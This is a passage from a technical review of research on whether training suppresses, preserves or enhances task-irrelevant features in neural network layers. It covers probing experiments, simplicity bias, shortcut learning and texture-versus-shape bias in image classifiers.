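Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found evidence that wide trained layers keep more features the task does not need than narrow ones do. They trained two digit classifiers, one with 20 units in the penultimate layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0% accuracy on MNIST. When they mapped the activation vectors in two dimensions, both networks had grouped the images by digit. Within these groups, the wide network also separated 4s with a closed top from open ones, 2s with a loop from those without, and 7s with a crossbar from plain ones. The narrow network did not separate these variants. On a version of MNIST with the digits shifted sideways by varying amounts, the wide layer arranged the images of each digit in a ring according to the shift. The narrow layer did not clearly encode the shift, although its network's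 accuracy on the digits was 96.0%, close to the wide network's 96.8%.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari repeated the comparison on small colour photographs, with networks that were narrow or wide throughout. The wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced. It did no better on the task itself, scoring 82% against the narrow network's 83%.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari conclude that a network with enough capacity can arrange its activations for classification without destroying other structure, though a narrow layer may still force it to lose some. Their maps compare trained networks with each other, so they do not show how much either network lost during training. A wide layer could keep more readable information about the shift than a narrow one, but less than it had with random weights. Settling the question for Trifeature would require training the same AlexNet at several widths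 and probing each version before and after training.

### Features that a network must first compute

Hermann and Lampinen probed only the last few layers, so they could observe only the fading of any non-target feature that had already formed. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, 2025) probed a network from its first layer to its last hidden layer. They found that some features the task does not need became much easier to read over successive layers before becoming harder to read.

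Their images come from an online game called Lost in Migration. Several birds appear on the screen, and the player must indicate as quickly as possible which way the central bird, the target, is facing. The surrounding birds, called flankers, all face the same way, which may or may not be the target's direction. There are four directions and seven layouts, and the group can appear almost anywhere on the screen. People are slower and less accurate when the flankers face a different way from the target.

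Jaffe and colleagues modelled 75 players, each with a separate network of six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each network turns the image into four numbers, one per direction, which determine how quickly evidence for each answer accumulates. The model chooses the first answer whose evidence reaches a threshold, and the time this takes gives the response time. Jaffe and colleagues fitted each model to one player's choices and response times, so it learned to reproduce that player's errors and delays as well as the correct answers.

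They probed each layer with a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses a different loss from the usual probe. To distinguish the target from the flankers, they used only images in which the two directions differed. Probes read the target's direction with 27% accuracy at the first layer, where chance was 25%, and with at least 97% at the fourth. Accuracy for the flankers' direction also started low, exceeded 90% at the third layer, and then fell towards the end. The layout also became easier to read and then harder. The position of the group on the screen became easier to read up to the sixth layer and slightly harder at the seventh.

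Part of the rise occurs because Jaffe and colleagues kept only the largest activation in each convolutional channel, wherever it occurred in the image. At the first layer, this value can show that an edge of some orientation exists but not where it is, so the probe can't determine which bird the edge belongs to. The full set of activations still contains that information. Deeper units respond to larger areas of the image, so a single unit can detect a whole bird, or a bird together with its neighbours. Jaffe and colleagues point out that these larger areas are necessary but not sufficient for the rise, and that they cannot explain the later fall.

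The network may compute the direction of birds it should ignore because it has to recognise which way a bird is facing before it can pick out the central one, and the same filters respond to all the birds. Jaffe and colleagues found support for this when they compared the subspace spanned by the probe's weights for the target with the one for the flankers, on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). The two subspaces were closely aligned at the third layer, as if the network had a single code for "a bird facing left", and became less aligned in later layers.

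Jaffe and colleagues also trained 75 networks of the same design in the ordinary way, to name the target's direction correctly. Information about the flankers, layout and position increased through the early and middle layers of these networks too, so imitating human errors does not cause the rise.

Jaffe and colleagues call the later fall "suppression", but they measured it between layers of trained networks, so in this report's terms it is a decline with depth. An untrained network would not have been a simple baseline, because the first two layers of their networks started with weights from a network already trained on ImageNet.

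The rise does show that a probe near the output can miss suppression by later layers. Colour is readable from random layers, so training can only leave it alone or make it harder to read. A complex feature, however, may be barely readable before training. Suppose the direction of the flankers is 30% decodable at the penultimate layer of a random network, while in the trained network it rises to 90% in the middle layers and falls to 60% at the penultimate layer. Comparing the networks only at the penultimate layer would show that training enhanced the feature, but not that the later layers made it considerably harder to read. Finding both effects requires probes at every layer of both networks.

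### Single units and whole layers

Jaffe and colleagues also measured how much information each unit alone carries about a feature. They sorted the unit's activations into ten bins, calculated the mutual information between the bin and the feature, and averaged over all units in the layer. This single-unit information about the flankers and the other irrelevant features fell much more steeply in the later layers than probe accuracy did. For the flankers in particular, a probe that could use the whole layer still did well.

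The difference arises because a probe can add up many weak signals. If 100 units each carry the same yes-or-no feature, with a signal 0.4 times as large as the unit's noise and noise that is independent across units, adding up the units gives an accuracy above 99.99%. Halving the signal cuts the information in a single unit by almost three quarters, from about 0.11 to 0.03 bits, but lowers the accuracy of the whole group only to 97.7%. The average information per unit can therefore fall sharply while a probe on a large layer loses little accuracy.

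A feature can also become harder to read from single units while the layer as a whole retains it. Between the fourth and sixth layers, single units came to carry less information about the target, which the network does need, but probes on the whole layer still read it almost perfectly. Jaffe and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the network encodes the target. In the middle layers, many units respond to one particular direction. Later, more units respond to combinations of features, and the direction has to be read from the pattern across them. Layer width may also contribute, since the sixth layer has 256 channels and the fifth has 128, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari found signs in their networks that each unit carries a smaller share of the information as a layer gets wider.

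How widely a network spreads information across its units depends on what it learns. Jaffe and colleagues also trained networks only to give correct answers. Single units in the fifth and sixth layers of these networks held substantially more information about target and flanker direction than those in the models of players, although probes on the whole layer scored about the same. Ordinary classifiers may therefore have a smaller gap between single units and whole layers.

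Some models made many more mistakes than others when the flankers faced the wrong way, but this difference had little to do with how much flanker information remained. Jaffe and colleagues found no layer where flanker direction was significantly easier to read in the more error-prone models when they used probe accuracy, and only one, the third, when they used single units. The angle between the codes for target and flanker direction was a better predictor. From the fourth layer on, models with codes closer to perpendicular made fewer of these mistakes. The networks trained for correct answers, whose accuracy did not suffer from misleading flankers, had the more nearly perpendicular codes from the third layer on. These are correlations between networks, and Jaffe and colleagues did not change the angle to see whether the errors changed too. But they suggest that a network can protect its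 answer from an irrelevant feature by keeping that feature's code close to perpendicular to the relevant one, even when much of the irrelevant feature is still readable.

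## Controlled experiments: an easy feature competes with a harder one

In the experiments so far, only one feature predicted the label, so the others did not help the networks classify. Real data often contain several predictive features. Most bananas are both yellow and curved, and a classifier could learn either property or both. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on data with two predictive features, training strengthened one much more than the other, which sometimes became harder to read than it had been with random weights.

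### Two features that both determine the label

Hermann and Lampinen made two features redundant by selecting Trifeature images in which each shape always had its own colour. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. A network trained on these 4,900 images could identify the class perfectly from either feature. A second set paired shape with texture in the same way. As before, the probes used images with uncorrelated features.

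| Redundant pair | Network | Easier to read after training | Where the other feature fell below its untrained baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour and shape | AlexNet | Colour | Last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer |
| Colour and shape | ResNet-50 | Colour | Penultimate layer, the only one probed |
| Shape and texture | AlexNet | Shape | Last convolutional layer |
| Shape and texture | ResNet-50 | Shape | No fall reported |

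Training can therefore suppress a feature that predicts the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened in the earlier of the probed layers but not in the penultimate layer, where the lower untrained baseline leaves less room for a drop.

In both pairs, training favoured the feature that probes could read more easily from the untrained network. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's suggestion that probes on an untrained network can predict which features training will favour, but two pairs are not much evidence for it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes later experiments that use synthetic data to vary a feature's predictivity separately from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract and use it.

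### A feature that predicts the label only some of the time

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which one feature determined the label and a second matched it with a set probability. In a shape task with a probability of 0.5, for example, half the triangles would be red and the rest would have other colours. They varied this probability from 0.1, which means no correlation when there are ten colours, to 0.9. They expected the second feature to become steadily easier to read as the correlation grew.

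Instead, training generally suppressed the second feature or left it unchanged relative to the untrained network, and the effect was about the same size across most of the range. Training slightly enhanced the feature only at 0.9. The pattern was similar in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.

The flat part of the curve makes sense for a fully trained network, because once it can read the shape, a colour that matches the shape 70% of the time adds nothing to its prediction. Before the network has learned the shape, colour would still help, and a stronger correlation would make it more helpful. That may be why the feature gained at 0.9, although the published results do not test this explanation.

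### An easy feature against a hard XOR

In these image experiments, at least one feature was always perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen designed a task without images to test whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label better.

The inputs are the 32-bit strings introduced earlier, with an easy linear feature in the first 16 bits and a hard feature in the last 16. The hard feature is the XOR of the first two bits in its half, and the other 14 bits in that half are noise. To create an example, Hermann and Lampinen first choose the label, which is 1 half of the time. For each half of the input, they randomly decide whether its feature will agree with the label, then draw 16 bits that give the feature the chosen value. The hard feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, so its predictivity is 0.9. The easy feature's predictivity varies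 between experiments from 0.5, which gives no information about the label, to 1.

The network has four hidden layers, with 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and an output unit that gives the probability of label 1. It trains on 256 examples. Hermann and Lampinen measure how much the network uses a feature by testing it on new examples in which the other feature is random with respect to the label.

When the easy feature was only weakly predictive, the network relied on the XOR. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network used it more and the XOR less. The network began to rely more on the easy feature than on the XOR before the two were equally reliable, and it already did so at a predictivity of 0.8.

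Relying on the easy feature lowers accuracy. With predictivities of 0.8 for the easy feature and 0.9 for the XOR, the two disagree in 26% of examples, and the XOR is right in 69% of those. The best possible classifier follows the XOR whenever they disagree and reaches 90% accuracy, while one that always follows the easy feature reaches 80%.

The training set was small but contained enough information to identify the XOR. The second half of the input has 120 pairs of bits. The XOR of the right pair matches the label in about 90% of the 256 examples, while the XOR of a wrong pair would rarely match in more than 65% by chance. A program that checked every pair would easily find the right one. The network's bias toward the easier feature therefore reflects how gradient descent learns, at least with this amount of data.

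### What the final hidden layer still contains

Probes on the last hidden layer could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when that feature did not predict the label at all, but they could read the XOR reliably only when the network was using it.

The output unit is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, so if the output tracks the XOR, a linear probe can do at least as well by copying that unit's weights. This part of the result follows from the architecture. The informative finding is that the XOR was hard to read when the network did not use it, even though the layer's 64 units were more than enough for both features.

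A linear probe could have missed an XOR stored in a nonlinear format. To check, Hermann and Lampinen compared linear probes with probes that had a hidden layer of 64 units, training both on the same 2,048 examples. The nonlinear probes did slightly better, mainly when the easy feature was moderately to highly predictive, but their accuracy also dropped sharply as the easy feature came to dominate.

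Before training, probes read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the harder XOR feature only at chance. Hermann and Lampinen describe the XOR feature as suppressed, but their experiment shows that an easy feature can prevent a network from building a harder one, not that it can remove one that was readable before training. The redundant image pairs are better evidence of removal.

Probes recovered single input bits more accurately than their XOR. They could read a bit from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature computed from that half was useless for the task. This is compatible with the poor scores for the XOR, because if a decoder reads each of two bits correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the XOR of its two answers is correct only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of cases.

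*Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"* shows how an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.65 competed with the usual XOR during training, averaged over five runs. The easy feature's decodability and the network's use of it both jumped early, when the XOR could not yet be decoded. As the network learned the XOR, both measures declined for the easy feature, though not to chance. At the end of training, the network still used the XOR in less than 80% of cases.

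Whether the easy feature counts as enhanced or suppressed can therefore depend on how long the network is trained. If training stopped when the probe's accuracy peaked, the feature would be clearly enhanced. With more training, it would be less enhanced, or possibly suppressed if the accuracy fell below its initial 75%.

### A digit stacked on a vehicle

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported a more extreme preference for the easy feature. Each image has an MNIST digit above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. In the first class, the digit is always a zero and the photograph always shows a car. In the second, the digit is always a one and the photograph always shows a truck. Either the digit or the photograph is enough to tell the classes apart, though the photograph is harder to use. GoogLeNet, an image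 network from 2014, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The experiments test which half a trained network uses by shuffling one half among the test images. For example, each image keeps its digit but receives the photograph from another image chosen at random, so the photograph no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on the shuffled half. If accuracy and the scores before the softmax both stay the same, the network's output does not depend on that half. The scores matter because a network could keep giving the right answer while becoming less confident.

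Four networks, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, classified the stacked images perfectly. Shuffling the digits destroyed their performance, but shuffling the photographs left even the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. The networks therefore gave the same confident answer for a zero on top of a truck as for a zero on top of a car.

This test measures whether the output depends on a feature, not whether a probe could decode it. It changes the input and records only the output, so the result would be the same whether the first layer had erased the information about the vehicle or the penultimate layer encoded it perfectly in directions the final classifier ignores. Later experiments recovered this information from such networks by retraining the final classifier.

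Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a case in which a network ignores a feature without erasing it. The network has one hidden layer, and its input contains one coordinate that separates the classes linearly and another that separates them only with a more complex boundary. During training, the weights on the linear coordinate grow, while those on the complex one stay close to their small random starting values. The hidden layer still receives the complex coordinate, but that coordinate contributes less and less relative to the linear one.

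Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds, using a method meant to make them learn more than the simplest feature, and probed their middle layers for the CIFAR half. Probes read the CIFAR half substantially less well from early-round networks than from late-round ones. The vehicle seems less readable in a network that relies on the digit than in one that has to learn the vehicle. But the comparison is between trained networks, so the early ones may have suppressed the vehicle, or the late ones may just have enhanced it.

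A network can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more reliable. Shah and colleagues created data with one linear feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many complex features that each allowed 100%. Along each complex feature, the two classes alternate over seven intervals. Fully connected networks used only the linear feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, even after a wide search over training settings. Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% from the same number of examples.

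The preference is sometimes weaker. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained on other combinations of MNIST and CIFAR images prioritized the digit but used the photograph when the digit alone did not predict the label well enough.

### The same features, different uses

Park, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) showed in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* that a classifier can stop using an object even when the features it receives have not changed. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph. The label was always the object, and the texture matched the label with a probability they controlled. They then trained linear classifiers on features from seven frozen sources, mostly pretrained image networks, and tested them on photographs with a misleading texture.

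| How often the texture matched the object in training | Classifier on frozen features: names the object | Names the texture's class | Whole network trained: names the object | Names the texture's class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0% | 100% |

In the frozen case, every row uses the same feature extractors, so the object was just as available in the last row as in the first. Yet the classifier rarely predicted it after training with a perfectly predictive texture. Someone who looked only at the classifier's answers might wrongly conclude that the object was no longer represented in the features.

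When the texture matched the correct class 75% of the time, it was less reliable than the object, which always matched. Classifiers on frozen features still named the object more often than the texture's class, while networks trained end to end strongly favoured the texture. One possible explanation is that the object is harder to learn than to read from existing features, since most of the frozen networks had already learned to recognize objects. But the two settings also used different networks, so the comparison can't show that this is the cause.

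### Strong features and readable features

When two features compete for one label, it is hard to separate the effects of complexity and redundancy. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues removed the competition by training networks to predict both features through separate outputs. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Both were fully decodable from the penultimate layer, but the easy one accounted for about ten times as much of the variation there.

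To measure how strongly the layer represented each feature, Lampinen and colleagues did the reverse of probing and predicted the activations from the feature. If h is the activation vector with its average subtracted and f is the value of the feature, the strength is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − h‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²),

where W is the best linear predictor. R² is the share of the layer's total variation that the feature accounts for.

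A feature can be much weaker than another in the same layer and still be just as decodable. Suppose a layer has two units with activations 10a and b, where a and b are independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first unit has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so a accounts for 99% of the variance and b for 1%. A probe can still read both features perfectly, because its weights can be set separately for each unit.

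Weaker features are more easily obscured by noise. If each unit in this example had random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a probe would still read feature *a* almost perfectly, but its accuracy for feature *b* would fall to 84%. A weak feature is therefore not the same as a suppressed one, though too little data or strong weight decay can make a weak feature look suppressed.

The easy feature's advantage came partly from being learned first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features narrowed but did not close. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

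The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in different ways. It can compute the XOR of two bits as "at least one, but not both", or as "only the first, or only the second". These methods produce different intermediate activations, and much of their variation is not a linear function of the XOR. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the variation all the patterns of the relevant input bits explained together. The gap disappeared only when they used this broader measure and also trained the hard feature first.

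They also trained new classifiers on the activations of such a layer to predict a label that agreed equally often with the easy and the hard feature. The classifiers used both features equally when both were only weakly predictive, but relied mostly on the easy one when both were highly predictive, although the hard one was fully decodable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that later layers of a network similarly favour the features that earlier layers represent strongly. That would be one way for a small early advantage to grow with depth.

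Simple features are not always the strongest, because a feature's strength depends on the architecture and training method as well as on its complexity. In ResNets trained to report the colour, shape and texture of a single object, shape accounted for the most variation, even though the networks learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and the questions were different, colour and texture were stronger than shape. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout developed a slight bias towards hard features.

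Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that such differences in strength can mislead researchers who summarise a layer by its largest sources of variation. In their example, a network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks that computed the same hard features could look less alike than networks doing different tasks.

They also point out that a network could in principle use a feature that no simple probe can read. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result affects the outcome but looks like noise to anyone without the key. The last step of an ordinary classifier is linear, so a simple probe can read the target feature from the penultimate layer, but the feature could be unreadable in earlier layers.

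### When the harder feature wins

Hermann and Lampinen's binary task had only 256 training examples. Two studies from 2026 varied this number and found that a complex feature can replace a simpler one when there is enough data.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts. One states the rule, which takes L bits, and the other corrects the rule's uncertainty about each label, which takes c bits per example on average. With N examples the total is

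L + N × c.

A simple feature has a low L. A more predictive feature has a low c. The cost of stating the rule is paid once, while the cost of its errors grows with every example, so the more predictive feature becomes the cheaper choice when

N > (L_hard − L_easy) / (c_easy − c_hard).

In the binary task, an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and a hard one with 0.9 leaves 0.47. The hard feature therefore saves about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits over 256 examples. By this account, the network should rely on the hard feature only if its rule takes at most 65 bits more to state than the easy feature's rule. With a hundred times as many examples, the limit would be about 6,500 bits. If the two features are redundant, neither saves any bits over the other, so the network should rely on the simpler one however much data there is, as happened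 with the coloured shapes and the stacked images.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while its shape was more complex and more reliable. Each image also had a watermark, a pattern of pixels along its right edge, which could improve predictions further, but only if the network memorised a large set of arbitrary patterns. The researchers measured reliance on each feature by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy, much as Shah and colleagues had done. As the training set grew, networks shifted from colour to shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another.

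The theory predicted the training-set size at which each switch occurred, and its predictions correlated with the observed sizes at 0.976. Making the colour less reliable caused the switch to shape to occur at a smaller training-set size, and adding more watermark patterns caused the switch to watermarks to occur at a larger one. The theory, which only considers rules based on a single feature, predicts a sudden jump, but actual networks switched gradually.

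To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how many extra bits the networks needed before learning it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The theory can therefore predict the outcome of a competition from how quickly networks learn each feature alone, but it does not explain why one feature takes longer to learn than another.

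The more complex feature that a network comes to rely on can be spurious. In this task, shape is the core feature because it defines the true label, while the watermarks only correlate with the label in the training data. With more data, networks switched first from a spurious feature to the core feature, and then to a more complex spurious feature.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared fully connected networks with Transformers. Each feature had its own block of bits, and its value was the parity of a fixed, unknown half of those bits, meaning whether that half contained an odd or even number of 1s. A longer block makes the feature harder to learn.

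In one experiment, an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with a second feature of 6 to 12 bits, whose predictivity ranged from 0.5 to 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination, even when it was the harder one. The simple feature's advantage in Hermann and Lampinen's task is therefore not a fixed property of networks, at least for parities of this size.

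Complex features were still harder to learn when Paren trained networks on five weak features with a predictivity of 0.6 and one perfectly predictive strong feature. With 8,000 examples, both the fully connected networks and the Transformers fitted the training data almost perfectly but had trouble learning the strong feature once it was 10 bits or longer. If the weak features had only two bits each, the trouble began once the strong feature reached 14 bits. When Paren supplied new examples at every step instead of reusing the same 8,000, the fully connected networks improved throughout, while the Transformers often did worse.

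More data can lower a Transformer's test accuracy if its training time stays the same. On a single 18-bit parity with no noise, Paren's Transformer reached 75.7% test accuracy with 8,000 examples but only 50.1%, which is chance, with 80,000. It could not fit the larger training set in the 10,000 steps allowed. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, it reached 100% with 80,000 examples. Marty and colleagues' theory has no term for training time, so it cannot predict this kind of failure.

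Transformers also learned unreliable features better than fully connected networks did, while fully connected networks learned long features better, especially with plenty of data. Paren's Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a related weakness in Transformers, which learned some parities from noisy inputs better than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, but failed on other Boolean functions. Controlled changes to the training objective linked these failures to the Transformers' bias towards simple functions.

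Marty et al. and Paren measured which features the networks used but did not probe their hidden layers. When more data makes a network switch from colour to shape, its later layers might suppress colour, or they might still encode it while the final classifier ignores it. The closest evidence is Hermann and Lampinen's training curve, in which the easy feature became less readable as the harder one took over, but could still be read at above-chance accuracy.

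## Observations of networks trained on natural images

In the controlled experiments, researchers decided which features would predict the label and how reliably. Researchers who study networks trained on ImageNet don't have this control, so they can't say in advance which features the task needs. For example, an elephant's outline, its wrinkled skin and the savannah behind it all help to identify it, but nobody knows exactly how much each contributes. These researchers also often compare the layers of a trained network without an untrained baseline, so much of their evidence concerns decline with depth rather than suppression.

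### Shape in networks that classify by texture

Geirhos and colleagues created a set of test images in which shape and texture conflict. They used neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the textures of another, to make images such as a knife with elephant skin. People usually call this image a knife, but networks trained on ImageNet more often call it an elephant, so many papers describe these networks as texture-biased.

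In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether networks trained on natural images still encode an object's shape when their answers don't reflect it. They used 1,200 images, each combining one of 16 shapes with one of 16 textures, so chance accuracy is 6.25%. They fitted linear probes for shape and texture to the activations of an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and recorded how often each network's own answer matched the shape or the texture.

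| Network and layer | Probe reads shape | Probe reads texture | Network's answer matches shape | Network's answer matches texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% | 15.7% | 44.9% |

Part of the gap between probes and answers probably arises because the probes were trained on stylised images and the networks were not. AlexNet's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture in almost half of the images. The lack of this training affects both features, but probes identified shape about four times as often as the networks' answers did, and texture only about twice as often. The networks therefore held a good deal of information about shape that their answers did not reflect.

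The probe scores for shape and texture are harder to compare with each other, because nobody knows how well an ideal observer could recognise either one in these images. When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the texture, the answers were right only 14.2% of the time. Also, style transfer relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the textures it produces may be unusually easy for similar networks to recognise.

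Comparing layers avoids this problem, since every layer receives the same images. Shape was easier to read than texture in all of AlexNet's convolutional layers, although texture became more readable from layer to layer. In the fully connected layers, texture continued to become more readable, while shape became less so. Shape also became less readable in ResNet-50 when the network averaged each channel over the image. Hermann and colleagues take these results as a sign that the classification layers remove shape information.

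This decline with depth was measured without an untrained baseline, so training may not be the cause. Hermann and Lampinen later found that features also became harder to read through the fully connected layers of an AlexNet with random weights. But all the features declined together in that network, whereas in the trained one texture became easier to read in the same layers where shape became harder. The architecture alone therefore probably doesn't explain the loss of shape in the trained AlexNet. The evidence that training causes this loss is weaker for ResNet-50, where the pooling step could make shape harder to read even with random weights.

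The preference for texture doesn't depend on the fully connected layers. Hermann and colleagues also bypassed them by training a linear classifier to name ImageNet classes directly from the final pooling layer of a similar AlexNet. On the stylised images, its answers still matched the texture twice as often as the shape, 36.5% against 18.2%, even though a probe trained on shape labels can read shape well from the same layer.

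The preference for texture over shape seems to come mainly from the training data. When Hermann and colleagues trained new networks on large letters made of small ones, the networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They also changed an ImageNet network's preference by altering its training photographs. In a standard ResNet-50, 19.5% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched the shape. Distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less severely and training for longer raised this to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

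A nearest-neighbour test shows how prominent texture is near the end of a ResNet-50. The test classifies each stylised image using the five images with the most similar activations in the penultimate layer. The result matched the texture but not the shape for 60.5% of images, and the shape but not the texture for 4.3%. In AlexNet's final pooling layer, the figures were 12.6% and 10.2%. Distances between activation vectors mostly reflect a layer's strongest features, so a layer can appear to contain almost only texture even when a probe can still read shape from it.

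Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the description "texture-biased" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed shape, texture or colour cues from images instead of making them conflict, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and that modern training methods and architectures greatly reduce this reliance. Medical imaging networks rely more on colour, and remote sensing networks more on texture. If the older networks were using small pieces of outline, their answers to the elephant-skinned knife show that they failed to use its overall shape, not necessarily that they ignored shape altogether.

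### Silhouettes and the last convolutional layers

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found most shape information in the last few layers of a network. This seems to contradict the fall that Hermann and colleagues saw, but the two groups measured different things. Islam and colleagues defined shape as the silhouette, meaning which pixels the object covers, whatever the object is.

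A ResNet's layers fall into five stages. Islam and colleagues froze the network and trained a read-out on the activations from one stage to label each pixel as object or background. The simplest read-out had a single layer of small filters, so it was a linear probe applied at every position. A second read-out predicted the class of object at each pixel. They scored both tasks by mean intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region of a class by the number in at least one of them, then averages the result over the classes.

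Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units in each stage respond to shape and how many to texture. They showed the network pairs of images that shared only a shape, such as the same photograph in two textures, and pairs that shared only a texture. If a unit's responses to the two images correlate strongly across pairs, the unit carries information about whatever the images share.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Object or background | Class at each pixel | Units for shape | Units for texture |
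| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 44.7 | 4.6 | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 14.1% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 59.6 | 10.9 | 14.6% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 70.8 | 33.9 | 15.3% | 37.9% |
| 5 | 70.6 | 50.9 | 17.0% | 33.8% |

The silhouette was easiest to read in the last two stages, but even in the fifth stage, about twice as many units responded to texture as to shape.

Unlike Hermann and colleagues, Islam and colleagues measured an untrained baseline. With random weights, the fifth stage scored 48.0 for the silhouette, compared with 70.6 after training on ImageNet. The untrained score overstates how well the silhouette can be read, because a read-out that calls every pixel background would score 35 if 70% of the pixels were background. Training the whole network to find silhouettes gave a score of 80.2. ImageNet training therefore enhances the silhouette considerably in the last convolutional stage,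 even though the network isn't trained to find it.

During training, the estimated share of units for shape grew in this stage and the share for texture shrank. The method divides a fixed number of units among shape, texture and everything else, so a gain for shape lowers the share for texture even if the units respond to texture exactly as before. The drop in texture's share therefore does not show that training suppresses texture.

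Some information about the silhouette did not reach the fifth and last stage. A read-out with access to all five stages scored 77.3, compared with 70.6 for the fifth stage alone. One likely reason is that the last stage represents the image on a much coarser grid than the early stages do. A coarse grid can't trace a thin leg or tail accurately, whatever the network has learned.

Islam and colleagues' results differ from those of Hermann and colleagues partly because the two groups examined different layers. Islam and colleagues stopped at the last convolutional stage, just before the pooling step where Hermann and colleagues found that shape became less readable in ResNet-50. Shape could become more readable up to that stage and less readable afterwards.

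The labels also matter, because a read-out can find a silhouette from texture without recognising the shape. If a dog is lying on a lawn, marking the furry pixels gives a good outline of the dog. When Islam and colleagues replaced the textures in the test photographs, the silhouette score for the network trained on ImageNet fell from above 70 to 45.7. A network trained on stylised images, where texture doesn't help with classification, scored 60.3. Much of the ordinary network's score therefore depended on familiar textures. In the images that Hermann and colleagues used, texture is almost useless for predicting the shape label, so their probes had to rely on shape.

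### Position and size

Position and size can become easier to read in later layers, even though an object's category does not depend on them. In 2016, neuroscientists reported this trend in both the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and an artificial network trained only to recognise categories. Their 5,760 images showed 64 objects, such as boats, chairs and faces, at random positions, sizes and angles against unrelated photographs. Linear decoders read all of these properties better from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than from earlier areas. In the network, the top hidden layer gave the best results for every property.

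This rise makes sense because the decoder has to locate an object, such as a boat, against a cluttered background. An early layer detects edges throughout the picture, but a linear decoder can't pick out the ones that belong to the boat. The network gradually separates the boat from the background, which it also has to do to recognise the boat. The position of an object in a photograph is therefore a complex feature, though the position of a single bright dot on a black screen would be a simple one. Jaffe and colleagues found a similar rise for the direction of birds, a feature their networks were supposed to ignore.

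Whether a feature seems to rise or fall can also depend on the measure. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, in brain scans, the match between activity patterns and a shape-based model fell from 18% to 10% along the human visual pathway, while the match with a category-based model rose from −6% to 40%. These figures measure how far shape and category determine which images produce similar activity overall. Like the nearest-neighbour test, they can fall for a feature that a linear decoder would still read well.

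### How early a network's own features become readable

In all of these studies, researchers chose the features in advance. Fel and colleagues instead extracted features from the network and calculated a complexity score for each. These features are directions in activation space, and they may not correspond to properties that people have names for.

They began with a ResNet-50 that classified 78.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Each of the 49 positions before its final pooling step supplied a separate activation vector, which gave about 58 million vectors across the 1.2 million training images. Fel and colleagues searched for 10,000 directions, ten per class, from which they could approximately rebuild any of these vectors:

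f(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀₀d₁₀₀₀₀.

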